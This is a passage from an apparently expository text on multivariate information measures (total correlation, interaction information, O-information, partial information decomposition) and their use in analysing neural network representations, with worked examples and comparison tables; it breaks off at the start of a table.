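The difference TC(Z) − TC(Z|Y) can also be used when no label is given. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, use it to measure how well a variable Y explains the dependence in a group. Their method, Total Correlation Explanation (CorEx), finds the Y that maximises this difference, considering every probabilistic rule that assigns one of k values to each row of the table. The difference is at most TC(Z), which it reaches when the units are independent given Y.

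One cause rarely explains everything, so CorEx sorts the observed variables into separate groups and infers one cause for each. It alternates between updating the causes and updating the groups, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of variables. One test used a personality survey in which about ten thousand people rated fifty statements. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that matched the five personality traits the survey was designed to measure, without being given the number of groups. None of the other clustering methods matched them exactly, although each was given the correct number. Independent component analysis came closest. It looks for underlying signals with as little total correlation among them as possible, but Ver Steeg and Galstyan point out that traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated.

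*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017) makes clear that "explained" has only a statistical meaning here. If the two linked coins that agree in 80% of throws each copied a hidden fair coin with probability 0.887, with independent errors, they would produce exactly their pattern, and the hidden coin would explain all 0.28 bits. But the pattern would be the same if there were no hidden coin and the second coin copied the first 80% of the time, so the throws alone cannot show whether the inferred cause exists.

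A flexible enough Y can also explain all the total correlation without being informative. The exclusive-or triple has a total correlation of 1 bit. Conditioning on one of its columns explains none of it, because the other two columns then determine each other. A variable with four values, one for each pattern in the table, explains the full bit, but it only lists the patterns. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that a representation that copies the data explains all the dependence in it. They therefore subtract the total correlation among the inferred causes, so that the best solution explains the data through independent causes.

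Ver Steeg compares the resulting objectives. Independent component analysis minimises the total correlation of the representation. An approach called common information minimises the conditional total correlation of the data given the representation. The later version of CorEx minimises the sum of the two. Minimising the sum again favours independent causes, which does not fit the personality data, although a further layer of causes can account for any dependence that remains in the first layer.

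### Independence given the class

Many training methods push units towards plain independence, in the hope that each will then stand for its own factor. The identity reveals a cost of this when the units are supposed to predict a label. Conditional total correlation is never negative, and the units together can't provide more information than the label's entropy, so

TC(Z) ≥ Σ I(Zᵢ;Y) − H(Y)

Ten units that each carry half a bit about a fair binary label must have a total correlation of at least 4 bits. If their total correlation were zero, the amounts of information they each carry about the label could add up to at most one bit, an average of a tenth of a bit per unit. Pace, Russo and Shanahan (2020) make the same point for two representations in *Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift*. The two can't be independent if both predict the label accurately,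 but they can be independent given the label.

Amjad and Geiger (2019), in *Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement*, propose class-conditional independence as the better target for classifiers. One advantage concerns the final step from units to label. If the units are independent given the class, the best classifier is naive Bayes, which lets each unit contribute its own evidence and adds the contributions up:

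log [p(Y=1|z) / p(Y=0|z)] = log [p(Y=1) / p(Y=0)] + Σ log [p(zᵢ|Y=1) / p(zᵢ|Y=0)]

Each of the two noisy dog units multiplies the odds of a dog by 0.9/0.1 = 9 when it fires, so if both fire, a dog is 81 times as likely as no dog. A binary unit contributes one of two amounts, so the expression is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, and a linear classifier is enough. Pinchaud (*Information theoretic learning of robust deep representations*, 2019) draws the same conclusion for binary units that together determine the label. Pinchaud also wants units to repeat information about the label, so that some can fill in when others are noisy or missing, and class-conditional independence permits this redundancy.

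The information bottleneck, a common training objective, rewards a representation T for predicting the label Y and penalises all the information T keeps about the input X. These aims conflict, since a representation that keeps nothing about the input can't predict the label. Amjad and Geiger show that the objective is equivalent to one that penalises only I(X;T|Y), the information about the input that remains once the label is known. Prediction error and I(X;T|Y) can both be zero at once, at least if the input determines the label. I(X;T|Y) is hard to calculate, so they replace it with an upper bound that treats the units as independent given the label. At its tightest, the bound exceeds the true value by exactly TC(T|Y). Minimising the bound therefore pushes the units towards independence given the label, just as minimising the usual bound, which ignores the label, pushes them towards unconditional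 independence.

The proposal is a draft that lists experiments Amjad and Geiger planned but had not run. They prefer conditional disentanglement to plain disentanglement "if some kind of disentanglement is preferable at all". They warn that the equivalence with conditional total correlation holds only if each unit's distribution within a class can take any shape. In practice, people usually choose a fixed family, such as Gaussians, and the equivalence can then fail.

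Pace and colleagues tested the two kinds of independence against each other, but between whole networks rather than single units. They trained several small networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0–4) and high (5–9), and penalised the total correlation between the networks' final layers. The labels were wrong in a quarter of cases. Each digit also had a colour that matched its noisy label 85% of the time, so colour was a better guide than shape and an ordinary network learned to rely on it. The penalty was meant to make one network use shape instead. They then made colour uninformative, which limited the highest possible accuracy to 75%, and trained a simple classifier on the frozen layers with 500 new examples.

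| Training | Digits: accuracy (%) | Rotated digits: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one network | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| Two networks, penalty on total correlation | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Two networks, penalty on conditional total correlation | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| Five networks, penalty on total correlation | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Five networks, penalty on conditional total correlation | 65.2 | 61.4 |

A simplified calculation shows why the conditional penalty suits this task. Suppose each network gives a binary output and the two classes are equally common. If both networks use colour, they make errors on the same images, and their total correlation given the label is 0.61 bits. If one uses colour and the other shape, their errors are independent and the total correlation given the label is 0. Without conditioning on the label, this desired solution still has a total correlation of 0.09 bits, which the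 networks can reduce only by predicting less accurately.

In the rotated version, a hidden binary variable both rotated the digits and altered the colours, so the two signals were no longer independent given the label. The conditional penalty still kept its lead with two networks, but with five it was no better than ordinary training. Both versions favour the method somewhat, because Pace and colleagues chose its settings on examples from the changed test data, and because the task contains exactly two signals, constructed to be independent or nearly independent given the label.

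But many real classes are unions, as "animal" covers cats and dogs. The OR case then applies, and a penalty on conditional total correlation would discourage a network from learning a clean cat unit and a clean dog unit. Making the label easy to read out doesn't justify the penalty either, since a linear classifier can tell whether at least one of the two units fires. The penalty also doesn't discourage exact copies of the label. A hundred units that all equal a fair binary label have a total correlation of 99 bits and a conditional total correlation of 0, so a network could fill a whole layer with duplicates without incurring any penalty.

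## Interaction information

The interaction information of three variables is the mutual information of two of them minus their conditional mutual information given the third:

II(A;B;C) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|C)

A positive value means that C accounts for some of the information A and B share. A negative value means that A and B share more information once C is known. The total correlation of two units is their mutual information, so interaction information is the two-unit case of TC(Z) − TC(Z|Y), with C as the label. C can also be a third unit, and A, B and C can each be a group of units.

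### Symmetry

The formula gives C a special place, but the result is the same whichever variable takes that place. Expanding both terms into entropies gives

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

I(A;B|C) = H(A,C) + H(B,C) − H(C) − H(A,B,C)

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

II(A;B;C) = H(A) + H(B) + H(C) − H(A,B) − H(A,C) − H(B,C) + H(A,B,C)

Swapping any two letters only reorders the terms. For example, let A and B be independent units that each fire half the time, and let C fire only if both do. Conditioning on C raises the mutual information between A and B from 0 to 0.19 bits. Conditioning on B raises the mutual information between A and C from 0.31 to 0.50 bits. In both cases, subtracting the conditional value from the unconditional one gives −0.19 bits.

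The value therefore describes the triple as a whole and can't show which variable depends on the others. If C is a label, the same entropies rearrange into the redundancy-synergy index for two units:

II(A;B;C) = I(A;C) + I(B;C) − I(A,B;C)

Mutual information and conditional mutual information are never negative. Interaction information is therefore at most the smallest of the three pairwise mutual informations, and at least the negative of the smallest of the three conditional mutual informations. For binary units, it lies between −1 and +1 bit.

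### Copies and exclusive-or

Three identical fair units reach the upper limit. Their individual entropies sum to 3 bits, each of the three pairs has a joint entropy of 1 bit, and all three units together also have 1 bit, so the interaction information is 3 − 3 + 1 = +1 bit. In the exclusive-or triple, each pair has a joint entropy of 2 bits, as do all three units together, so the interaction information is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit.

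| Three binary units | I(A;B) | I(A;B given C) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A and B each match C on 90% of inputs, with independent errors | 0.32 | 0 | +0.32 |
| All independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B identical, C independent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C fires only if both A and B do | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Exclusive-or that holds on 90% of inputs | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
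| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If A and B both respond to C and are otherwise unrelated, the interaction information can't be negative, because conditioning on C removes all the information A and B share. It can't be positive when A and B are independent and both affect C, since they then share no information that conditioning could remove.

Researchers traditionally took positive interaction information as a sign of redundancy and negative interaction information as a sign of synergy, which made the two mutually exclusive, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed the partial information decomposition, which measures each separately, and showed that interaction information, in the sign convention used here, is redundancy minus synergy. The sign therefore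 shows which of the two is larger, and a triple can contain both.

### Names and signs

The psychologist William McGill introduced interaction information in *Multivariate information transmission* (McGill, 1954), published in *Psychometrika*, as a tool for contingency tables, which count how often each combination of values occurs. The values of a set of binary units can be summarized in such a table. McGill also pointed out a relation to the analysis of variance, a statistical method in which two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. J. E. Keith Smith at the University of Michigan and W. R. Garner at Johns Hopkins independently developed several of the same indices.

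McGill described interaction information as the "gain (or loss)" in what two variables transmit when we also know the third. If we count a gain as positive, interaction information is I(A;B|C) − I(A;B), and synergy is positive. In 2003, Bell named a closely related quantity co-information. For three variables, co-information has the opposite sign and equals I(A;B) − I(A;B|C).

Both sign conventions are still in use. Williams and Beer keep McGill's sign, as does *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, which applies the quantity to the columns of machine-learning datasets. Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2015), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, and Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, count redundancy as positive and call the quantity co-information. The name does not reliably indicate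 the sign, because some authors use "interaction information" and "co-information" interchangeably, and others call the same quantity "synergy" or "multiple mutual information".

The quickest way to identify a paper's sign convention is to check the value it gives for the exclusive-or. A value of −1 means that positive values indicate redundancy, and +1 means that they indicate synergy. *Interaction Information*, in the documentation of the Python information theory library dit, gives −1 for co-information and +1 for interaction information on the same exclusive-or data. If a paper has no such example, its formula shows the convention. Positive values indicate redundancy if the unconditional term comes first or if the entropies of the single variables have a plus sign. The two conventions agree whenever the number of variables is even, so an example with four variables can't distinguish them.

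### How cancellation hides structure

Suppose that group A consists of the units S and P, and group B of an exact copy of S and a unit Q. S, P and Q are independent and each fires half the time. The label Y records whether S fires and whether exactly one of P and Q fires. Either group alone reveals whether S fires, so the groups share one bit about Y. Only both groups together reveal whether exactly one of P and Q fires, which is one bit of synergy. Each group alone provides one bit about Y and the two together provide two, so the interaction information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

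| System | I(A;B) | I(A;Y) | I(B;Y) | I(A,B;Y) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and Y independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B each reveal a different bit of Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared bit and joint bit, as above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each pair of variables has its own shared coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same information about the label throughout, although only the third contains any redundancy or synergy. The two bottom rows are the distributions from *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*. They have equal total correlation, equal dual total correlation, and the same entropy for every subset of A, B and Y, so no formula built from those entropies can distinguish them, as dit's *(Stumbling Blocks) On the Road to Understanding Multivariate Information Theory* points out.

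Here, splitting the groups and the label into their binary parts separates the +1 from the −1. But cancellation can also occur among three single binary units, where there is nothing left to split. Suppose 12,000 inputs produce these patterns:

| Units that fire | Inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| All three | 4,000 |
| A and B only | 1,000 |
| A and C only | 1,000 |
| B and C only | 1,000 |

Three units, A, B and C, each fire on half of the inputs, and no unit ever fires alone. Each pair agrees on five inputs out of six and has 0.35 bits of mutual information. The total correlation of the three units is 1.05 bits, but their interaction information is only 0.001 bits. If C is the label, A and B each provide 0.35 bits about it and together provide 0.70 bits, as if they carried separate information.

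### Four variables

For more variables, the definition repeats the same step. The interaction information of four variables is that of three of them minus its average value given the fourth:

II(A;B;C;D) = II(A;B;C) − II(A;B;C|D)

For four identical fair units, the first term is +1. Given D, the others are constant, so the second term is 0 and the result is +1. Now let A, B and C be independent fair units, and let D fire if an odd number of them do. This is four-variable parity, which extends the exclusive-or. The first term is 0 because A, B and C are independent. Given D, any two of them determine the third through the exclusive-or or its negation, so the second term is −1. The result is 0 − (−1) = +1.

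Pure redundancy and pure synergy thus have the same value, +1, under either sign convention. Williams and Beer, who made this comparison, traced the failure to the formula, which for four variables adds the synergy of all three sources to the redundancy among all three and then subtracts several mixed terms. dit's *Partial Information Decomposition* calls the usual reading of the sign "at best misleading" for this reason. With five variables the two values differ again, at +1 for copies and −1 for parity, so the meaning of the sign depends on the number of variables.

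Interaction information can also fail when an irrelevant variable is included. Timme and colleagues added an unrelated unit to an exclusive-or triple and found a four-variable interaction information of 0, although any two units in the triple still determine the third. Conditioning on the unrelated unit leaves the triple's value at −1, so the four-variable value is −1 − (−1) = 0. The total correlation of the four units is still 1 bit.

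Three units and a label make four variables, so a study of feature triplets can run into this problem. The redundancy-synergy index still distinguishes redundancy from synergy here. It is 3 − 1 = +2 for three copies of a label and 0 − 1 = −1 for parity. A later section covers the O-information, which equals interaction information for three variables and is better suited to larger groups.

### Krippendorff's objection

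Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, argued for four decades that interaction information doesn't measure interaction. His *Q* (1980), named after a common symbol for the quantity, ends with a "strong warning against its use". His *Information of Interactions in Complex Systems* (2009) calls such measures "mere arithmetic artifacts".

The objection starts from an accounting equation:

TC(A;B;C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C) + I(B;C) − II(A;B;C)

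Krippendorff learned to use equations of this kind from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who wanted to divide a system's information among its parts. Krippendorff (2022), in *critique of chapter 4*, recalls losing confidence in these equations because some of the amounts came out negative. Three identical units illustrate the difficulty. Their pairwise mutual informations add up to 3 bits, but their total correlation is only 2 bits, because once A matches B and B matches C, the match between A and C adds nothing. The interaction information of +1 corrects for counting that redundant match and does not reflect a three-way interaction.

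Krippendorff also argued that the calculation relies on products that are not probabilities. Interaction information is the average of log₂(q/p), where p is the probability of a pattern and

q(a,b,c) = p(a,b) · p(a,c) · p(b,c) / [p(a) · p(b) · p(c)]

The average can be positive only when the values of q do not add up to 1, because otherwise it is minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the exclusive-or, q is ⅛ for each of the eight patterns, so the values add up to 1, and the average is −1. For three identical units, q is 1 when all fire and 1 when none does, so the values add up to 2.

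Krippendorff wanted to measure interaction in the sense of a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of each pattern's probability as a sum of terms. For binary units with values 0 and 1, the model is

log₂ p(a,b,c) = θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂b + θ₃c + θ₄ab + θ₅ac + θ₆bc + θ₇abc

Dropping the last term and fitting the others to the observed frequencies of each pair gives the pairwise model. (Patterns that never occur require a limit in which some weights become infinite.) The pairwise model has the highest entropy of all distributions with those pair frequencies, and the three-way component is its entropy minus the actual joint entropy. The component is never negative and is zero only if the pairwise model reproduces the full table. Krippendorff's algorithm approximates the component step by step, and Hernández and colleagues derive the same quantity from work by Amari.

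| Three variables | Interaction information | Interaction information of the pairwise model | Three-way component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C fires only if both A and B do | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared bit and joint bit | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| The 12,000 inputs above | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Each pair has its own shared coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table supports Krippendorff's main point. The second row has net synergy but no three-way component, because only one distribution has its pair frequencies, as a calculation in dit confirms. The fourth and fifth rows have a substantial three-way component but an interaction information of about zero. In the fifth row, the pairwise model predicts that exactly one unit fires on 1,500 of the 12,000 inputs, but this never happens.

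Three-way components occur in real data. Hernández and colleagues treated words as binary variables, present or absent in a part of a text, and found that the chance of a word appearing depends on pairs of nearby words as well as on single ones. "Cell" might suggest a phone or a prisoner and "wax" a candle, but together they suggest bees. However, Hernández and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of the vertebrate retina by Schneidman and colleagues, in which pairwise correlations accounted for about 90% of the dependence among neurons. Where that holds, most nonzero interaction information comes from pairwise links.

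The main reply to Krippendorff uses Krippendorff's own formula to treat interaction information as the difference between two quantities. Under the sign convention that makes redundancy positive, interaction information equals R − I, where I is the three-way component and R is a redundancy that arises among the pairwise links. *Redundancy in Systems Which Entertain a Model of Themselves* (2010), by Loet Leydesdorff, who studies science and technology, accepts that a value of zero indicates only that R and I are equal, and treats the difference as worth measuring. It also takes R as the trace of a model that a system has of itself, a much bolder claim that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Krippendorff called attempts to salvage the measure "an exercise in futility". In a later reply, Leydesdorff conceded that the quantities are not probabilities and defended them as possibly "second-best".

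Van Santen and colleagues give R a simpler meaning. They show that it is the interaction information of the pairwise model, so that

II = II(pairwise model) − three-way component

Each row of the table satisfies this equation. R is therefore the net redundancy the data would have if they had no structure beyond pairwise, and it can be negative, as in the second row. Van Santen and colleagues add that a standard likelihood-ratio test can check whether the three-way component is larger than chance would produce.

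Krippendorff's objection rules out using interaction information to test whether pairwise counts are enough to rebuild the full table. That test requires the three-way component. Interaction information can still show whether two units mostly repeat or mostly complement each other about a label. All seven entropies in its formula come from proper probabilities, and it is exactly the number of bits by which conditioning on the third variable lowers the information the other two share.

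### Values near zero

A value near zero means only that, on average, learning any one of the three variables hardly changes how much information the other two share. So for two units and a label, the information each unit provides about the label on its own roughly adds up to what the two provide together.

Variables with zero interaction information can still be dependent. For example, two identical fair units and an unrelated third have an interaction information of 0 but a total correlation of 1 bit. As the cancellation examples show, redundancy and synergy can also both be present, and pairwise counts may not be sufficient.

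Van Santen and colleagues show that, in any decomposition whose parts are all non-negative, the amount of redundancy and synergy that cancels can't exceed the smallest of I(A;Y), I(B;Y), I(A;Y|B) and I(B;Y|A). Measuring these terms can therefore justify stronger conclusions than interaction information alone. If the interaction information is 0 and unit A provides only 0.02 bits about the label, redundancy and synergy are each at most 0.02 bits. In the example with the shared bit and the joint bit, the limit is 1 bit, which doesn't rule out substantial cancellation.

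Hernández and colleagues derive a similar bound for the three-way component, which can't exceed the smallest pairwise mutual information minus the interaction information. If the interaction information is near zero and one pair of units is almost independent, the three-way component must be small. For the 12,000 inputs, the bound is 0.35 bits and the component is 0.26 bits.

Like total correlation, interaction information is small for units that rarely fire, even when they depend on one another completely. Three identical units that fire on one input in a thousand have an interaction information of 0.011 bits. If A and B fire independently on one input in 200 each and C is their exclusive-or, the value is about −0.010 bits. The first triple is as redundant as its firing rates allow, and the second is as synergistic. Dividing positive values by the smallest pairwise mutual information, and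 negative values by the smallest conditional mutual information, gives +1 for the first triple and −1 for the second. Estimates from few inputs tend to be biased towards synergy, as discussed in the section on estimation.

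## More than three variables

Interaction information is +1 bit both for four identical units and for four-variable parity, so it can't reliably distinguish redundancy from synergy in larger groups, and other measures are needed. O-information is a single number that treats all variables alike, so it doesn't distinguish a label from the units. The average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability do use a label, but very different mixtures of information can have the same average. Partial information decomposition is meant to measure redundant, unique and synergistic information separately, but researchers still disagree about how to define these parts.

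### O-information

O-information is the total correlation of n units minus their dual total correlation:

Ω = TC − DTC = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all units except Xᵢ)]

The O-information, which is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation, is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Rosas and colleagues named it as shorthand for "information about organisational structure", replacing the older name "enigmatic information". Four identical units have a total correlation of 3 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit, so their O-information is +2 bits. Four-variable parity has a total correlation of 1 bit and a dual total correlation of 3 bits, so its O-information is −2 bits.

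For three variables, O-information equals interaction information. Total correlation and dual total correlation are then both sums of two terms:

TC = I(A;B) + I(C;A,B)

DTC = I(A;B|C) + I(C;A,B)

The last term is the same in both lines, so the difference is I(A;B) − I(A;B|C). For four variables, O-information is the sum of two interaction informations, each with a pair of variables treated as one:

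Ω = II(A;B;{C,D}) + II({A,B};C;D)

In four-variable parity, A and B are independent, but they determine each other given C and D, so the first term is 0 − 1 = −1. A and B together provide no information about C, but they determine it given D, so the second term is also −1. For four identical units, both terms are +1. Rosas and colleagues show that the O-information of n variables is a sum of n − 2 such terms, which is why its sign means the same thing in larger groups.

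| Number of units | Interaction information: copies | Interaction information: parity | O-information: copies | O-information: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | +8 | −8 |

The O-information of n binary units is at most n − 2 bits and at least 2 − n bits. It reaches the maximum only when all the units copy one fair bit, and the minimum only when n − 1 units are independent fair bits and the last is their parity. Swapping ones and zeros in any of the units leaves these values unchanged.

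Adding an independent unit also leaves O-information unchanged, because O-information adds across independent groups and is 0 for a single unit. For example, an exclusive-or triple still has an O-information of −1 after an unrelated unit is added, whereas the interaction information of the four units is 0.

O-information does not detect dependence confined to separate pairs. Any two units have an O-information of 0, even if they are identical. A hundred independent pairs of identical fair units have a total correlation of 100 bits and an O-information of 0, so a researcher using O-information to look for duplicate features would miss all of them. Redundancy and synergy can also cancel, as they do when a group contains one triple of identical fair units and one independent exclusive-or triple.

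A nonzero O-information doesn't show which units in the group depend on each other. For 20 binary units, O-information ranges from −18 to +18. By a bound from Rosas and colleagues, it must exceed +17 before we can conclude that every pair is dependent. For example, it is exactly +17 for 19 identical fair units and one unit independent of them. At +15, we can conclude only that every group of five units has a total correlation of at least 1 bit.

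O-information needs far fewer entropies than interaction information, which uses the entropy of every subset of units. For 20 units, O-information needs 41 entropies and interaction information needs more than a million. But 21 of the 41 are joint entropies of 19 or 20 units, which are hard to estimate from limited data.

### Many units and one label

If one variable is a label, O-information may count redundancy that has nothing to do with it. Suppose three identical fair units are unrelated to the label. The O-information of the four variables is +1, while the redundancy-synergy index is 0, because no unit provides any information about the label. Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, give the exact relation:

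index = Ω(units and label) − Ω(units, given the label)

In the example, the units still have an O-information of +1 given the label, so the index is 1 − 1 = 0. With two units, the last term is always 0, so the two measures agree for three variables.

The same paper interprets the index as a comparison between two models of the data. In the first, the label influences each unit separately. In the second, the units are independent and jointly influence the label. With enough data, the index is the average log-likelihood advantage, in bits per row, of the best-fitting version of the first model over that of the second. For example, two units that each match a "dog" label on 90% of photographs, with independent errors, have an index of 0.32, so after 100 photographs the first model makes the data about 2³², or four billion, times as probable as the second does.

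The size of the index is harder to interpret. Ten copies of a fair binary label have an index of +9, while ten units whose parity gives the label have an index of −1, although the first case is as purely redundant as the second is synergistic. Gutknecht and colleagues explain the asymmetry by dividing by the information that all the units carry together. They define two quantities, the average degree of redundancy r̄ and the average degree of vulnerability v̄:

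r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other units) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

The first is the number of single units that can supply a typical bit of information about the label. The second is the number of units that a typical bit can't do without. Both range from 0 to n. The formula for r̄ turns the index into

index = (r̄ − 1) · I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

A positive index therefore means that, on average, more than one unit can supply each bit. A bit that ten units can supply adds ten times as much to the average as one that a single unit can supply. Synergistic bits count as zero, whether they require two units or ten.

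Gutknecht and colleagues also define a dual index, (1 − v̄) · I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y), which is positive when v̄ is below 1. If no part of the information is negative, a positive value means that some of it remains whichever single unit is lost. In the table, the label is a fair binary variable and the units together determine it.

| Units and label | r̄ | v̄ | Index | Dual index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the label | 3 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
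| The label is the parity of three independent units | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| One copy of the label and two unrelated units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy, and two other units whose exclusive-or is the label | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Two separate pairs of units, each with the label as its exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The first three rows are the examples Gutknecht and colleagues use. The last row shows why synergy and vulnerability differ. No single unit provides any information about the label, so all the information is synergistic at the level of single units. Yet deleting any one unit loses no information about the label, because the other pair still gives it. The same combination of zeros occurs when any two of three units supply the information but no single unit does. For two units, synergy and vulnerability are the same.

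In the fourth row, the copy is the only unit that provides the label on its own, but deleting it would lose nothing, at least if the next layer could compute the exclusive-or of the other two.

Real groups can contain large amounts of both redundancy and vulnerability. Suppose a label consists of two independent bits. Ten units copy the first bit, and the parity of ten others gives the second. Then r̄ and v̄ are both 5, the index is +8 and the dual index is −8. Reporting only one of the two indices would make the group look either highly redundant or highly fragile.

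The two averages can also rise together. Gutknecht and colleagues analysed a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to a four-bit message so that the receiver can correct one error. They treated the seven received bits as units and one message bit as the label. Without noise, one received bit equals the label and the others determine it, so r̄ is 1 and v̄ is 0, as in the fourth row. As noise increases, r̄ falls and then returns towards 1, while v̄ rises and then falls towards 1, and both increase over part of the range.

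If no part of the information is negative, at least a fraction 1 − r̄ of it must be synergistic, since every other part has a degree of redundancy of 1 or more. For example, if r̄ is 0.3, at least 70% of the information requires several units. If r̄ is above 1, some of the information must be redundant, but some may also be synergistic. Measuring how much of each there is requires a full decomposition.

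### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two units carry about a label into four parts: redundant, unique to A, unique to B, and synergistic. Take the earlier example known as the AND gate, in which units A and B fire independently on half of the inputs each and the label Y is 1 only if both fire. Each unit alone provides 0.311 bits about the label, and the two together provide 0.811 bits, so the parts must satisfy three equations:

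redundant + unique to A = 0.311

redundant + unique to B = 0.311

redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic = 0.811

Three equations can't determine four unknowns. They fix only the difference between redundancy and synergy, which is the interaction information of −0.189. If no part is negative, redundancy can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.311 bits. Measures that rule out negative parts each pick a point in this range, while those that allow them can fall outside it. Van Santen and colleagues compare several of the first kind:

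| Measure | Redundant | Unique to each unit | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA, and Williams and Beer's original measure | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

The measures disagree because the equations give the amount of information each unit provides about the label, while redundancy depends on whether the units provide the same information. If either A or B is silent, the label must be 0. On a quarter of inputs both are silent, so either one is enough to determine the label. On half of inputs exactly one is silent, and only that unit determines the label. Whether the two independent units share information about the label here depends on how sharing is defined.

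BROJA, named for the initials of its five inventors, assumes that redundancy depends only on how each unit relates to the label separately. If A and B were identical units that fired on every input with label 1 and on a third of the inputs with label 0, each would have the same relation to the label as an input to the AND gate, so BROJA must assign both cases the same redundancy. The redundancy of identical units is all the information either provides about the label, here 0.311 bits. The AND gate therefore also gets 0.311 bits, although its units are independent. Critics object that this assumption introduces a correlation between the units that the data don't contain.

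Hi-Fi, which began as a method for ranking the importance of input features, assigns as little redundancy and synergy as the data allow. Van Santen and colleagues show that Hi-Fi, BROJA and several other methods each find the largest net redundancy among a set of distributions that match the data in certain respects. Hi-Fi preserves the whole table, so its set contains only the data's own distribution. BROJA preserves only the two unit-label tables, which allows more redundancy.

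Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of decomposition. Every decomposition without negative parts assigns the AND gate at least 0.189 bits of synergy. Deleting A always loses 0.5 bits, because that loss is the sum of A's unique information and the synergy. But the claim that A contains no unique information holds under BROJA and fails under Hi-Fi.

Decomposition is most useful when redundancy and synergy cancel in the interaction information. In the earlier example with a shared bit and a joint bit, the interaction information is 0, but the BROJA decomposition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

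### Why no measure has won

Williams and Beer's original measure takes, for each value of the label, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two units provide about that value, and averages the results. Critics soon found that it can count different information as redundant. If the label lists the states of two independent fair units, each unit provides a different bit, but the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy because the amounts are equal.

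Attempts to fix this have produced many alternatives. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, check 19 measures against 20 proposed properties and find no consensus on which measure is best. BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, but gives a full decomposition only for two units.

Some of the properties contradict one another. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can satisfy all three of these requirements:

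- No part is negative.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule: redundancy about a label with two components is the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other, given the first.
- Renaming the values of a variable changes nothing.

Ordinary mutual information satisfies all three. The proof uses two units, A and B, and their exclusive-or, C. The label is the pair (A, C). The chain starts with A. Unit B provides no information about A, so the units share no information about it. Given A, unit A is constant and provides no information about C, so the units again share none. The total redundancy is 0 bits.

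If we start with C, the first term is 0 because neither unit alone provides any information about C. But given C, each unit determines A, so they share the full bit. The total is 1 bit, even though the label (C, A) is only (A, C) in the other order. Any two of the requirements can hold together, so a designer must choose which one to give up.

With three or more units, Matthias and colleagues prove another conflict, strengthening an earlier theorem by Rauh and colleagues. Their result replaces the chain rule with a requirement drawn from the troubling case above, that two independent units share no information about a label that just lists their states. Let the units be an exclusive-or triple and let the label list all three. Each unit provides 1 bit about the label, for a total of 3 bits, but the label's entropy is only 2 bits. If no part is negative, some pair must therefore share information.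 But any two units determine the third, so the label is equivalent to a list of that pair's states. Since each pair is independent, the requirement implies that no pair shares information about the label.

Liardi and colleagues independently prove that the chain rule also conflicts with the axioms on which Williams and Beer built their framework. They then use an automatic theorem prover to look for the largest sets of compatible properties. For two units, the known theorems rule out only the chain rule for a measure that satisfies those axioms. No existing measure has all of the other 19 properties, which may mean that there are more contradictions to find. Two measures, I_PM and I_SX, keep the chain rule and allow negative parts. Their inventors interpret these parts as misinformation, meaning that a unit can make the true value of a label look less likely.

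The size of the decomposition is a separate obstacle. It has 4 parts for two units, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. A study of dozens of features therefore has to rely on summaries such as r̄ and v̄, which do not depend on the choice of measure.

### Same entropies, different structure

O-information, r̄ and v̄ share a blind spot with the earlier measures, because they too use only entropies. The two distributions from *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, one with only pairwise links and one with only three-way links, expose it. Ryan James and James Crutchfield build both from fair coins a, b and c, giving each of three variables two binary components:

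| Variable | Dyadic distribution | Triadic distribution |
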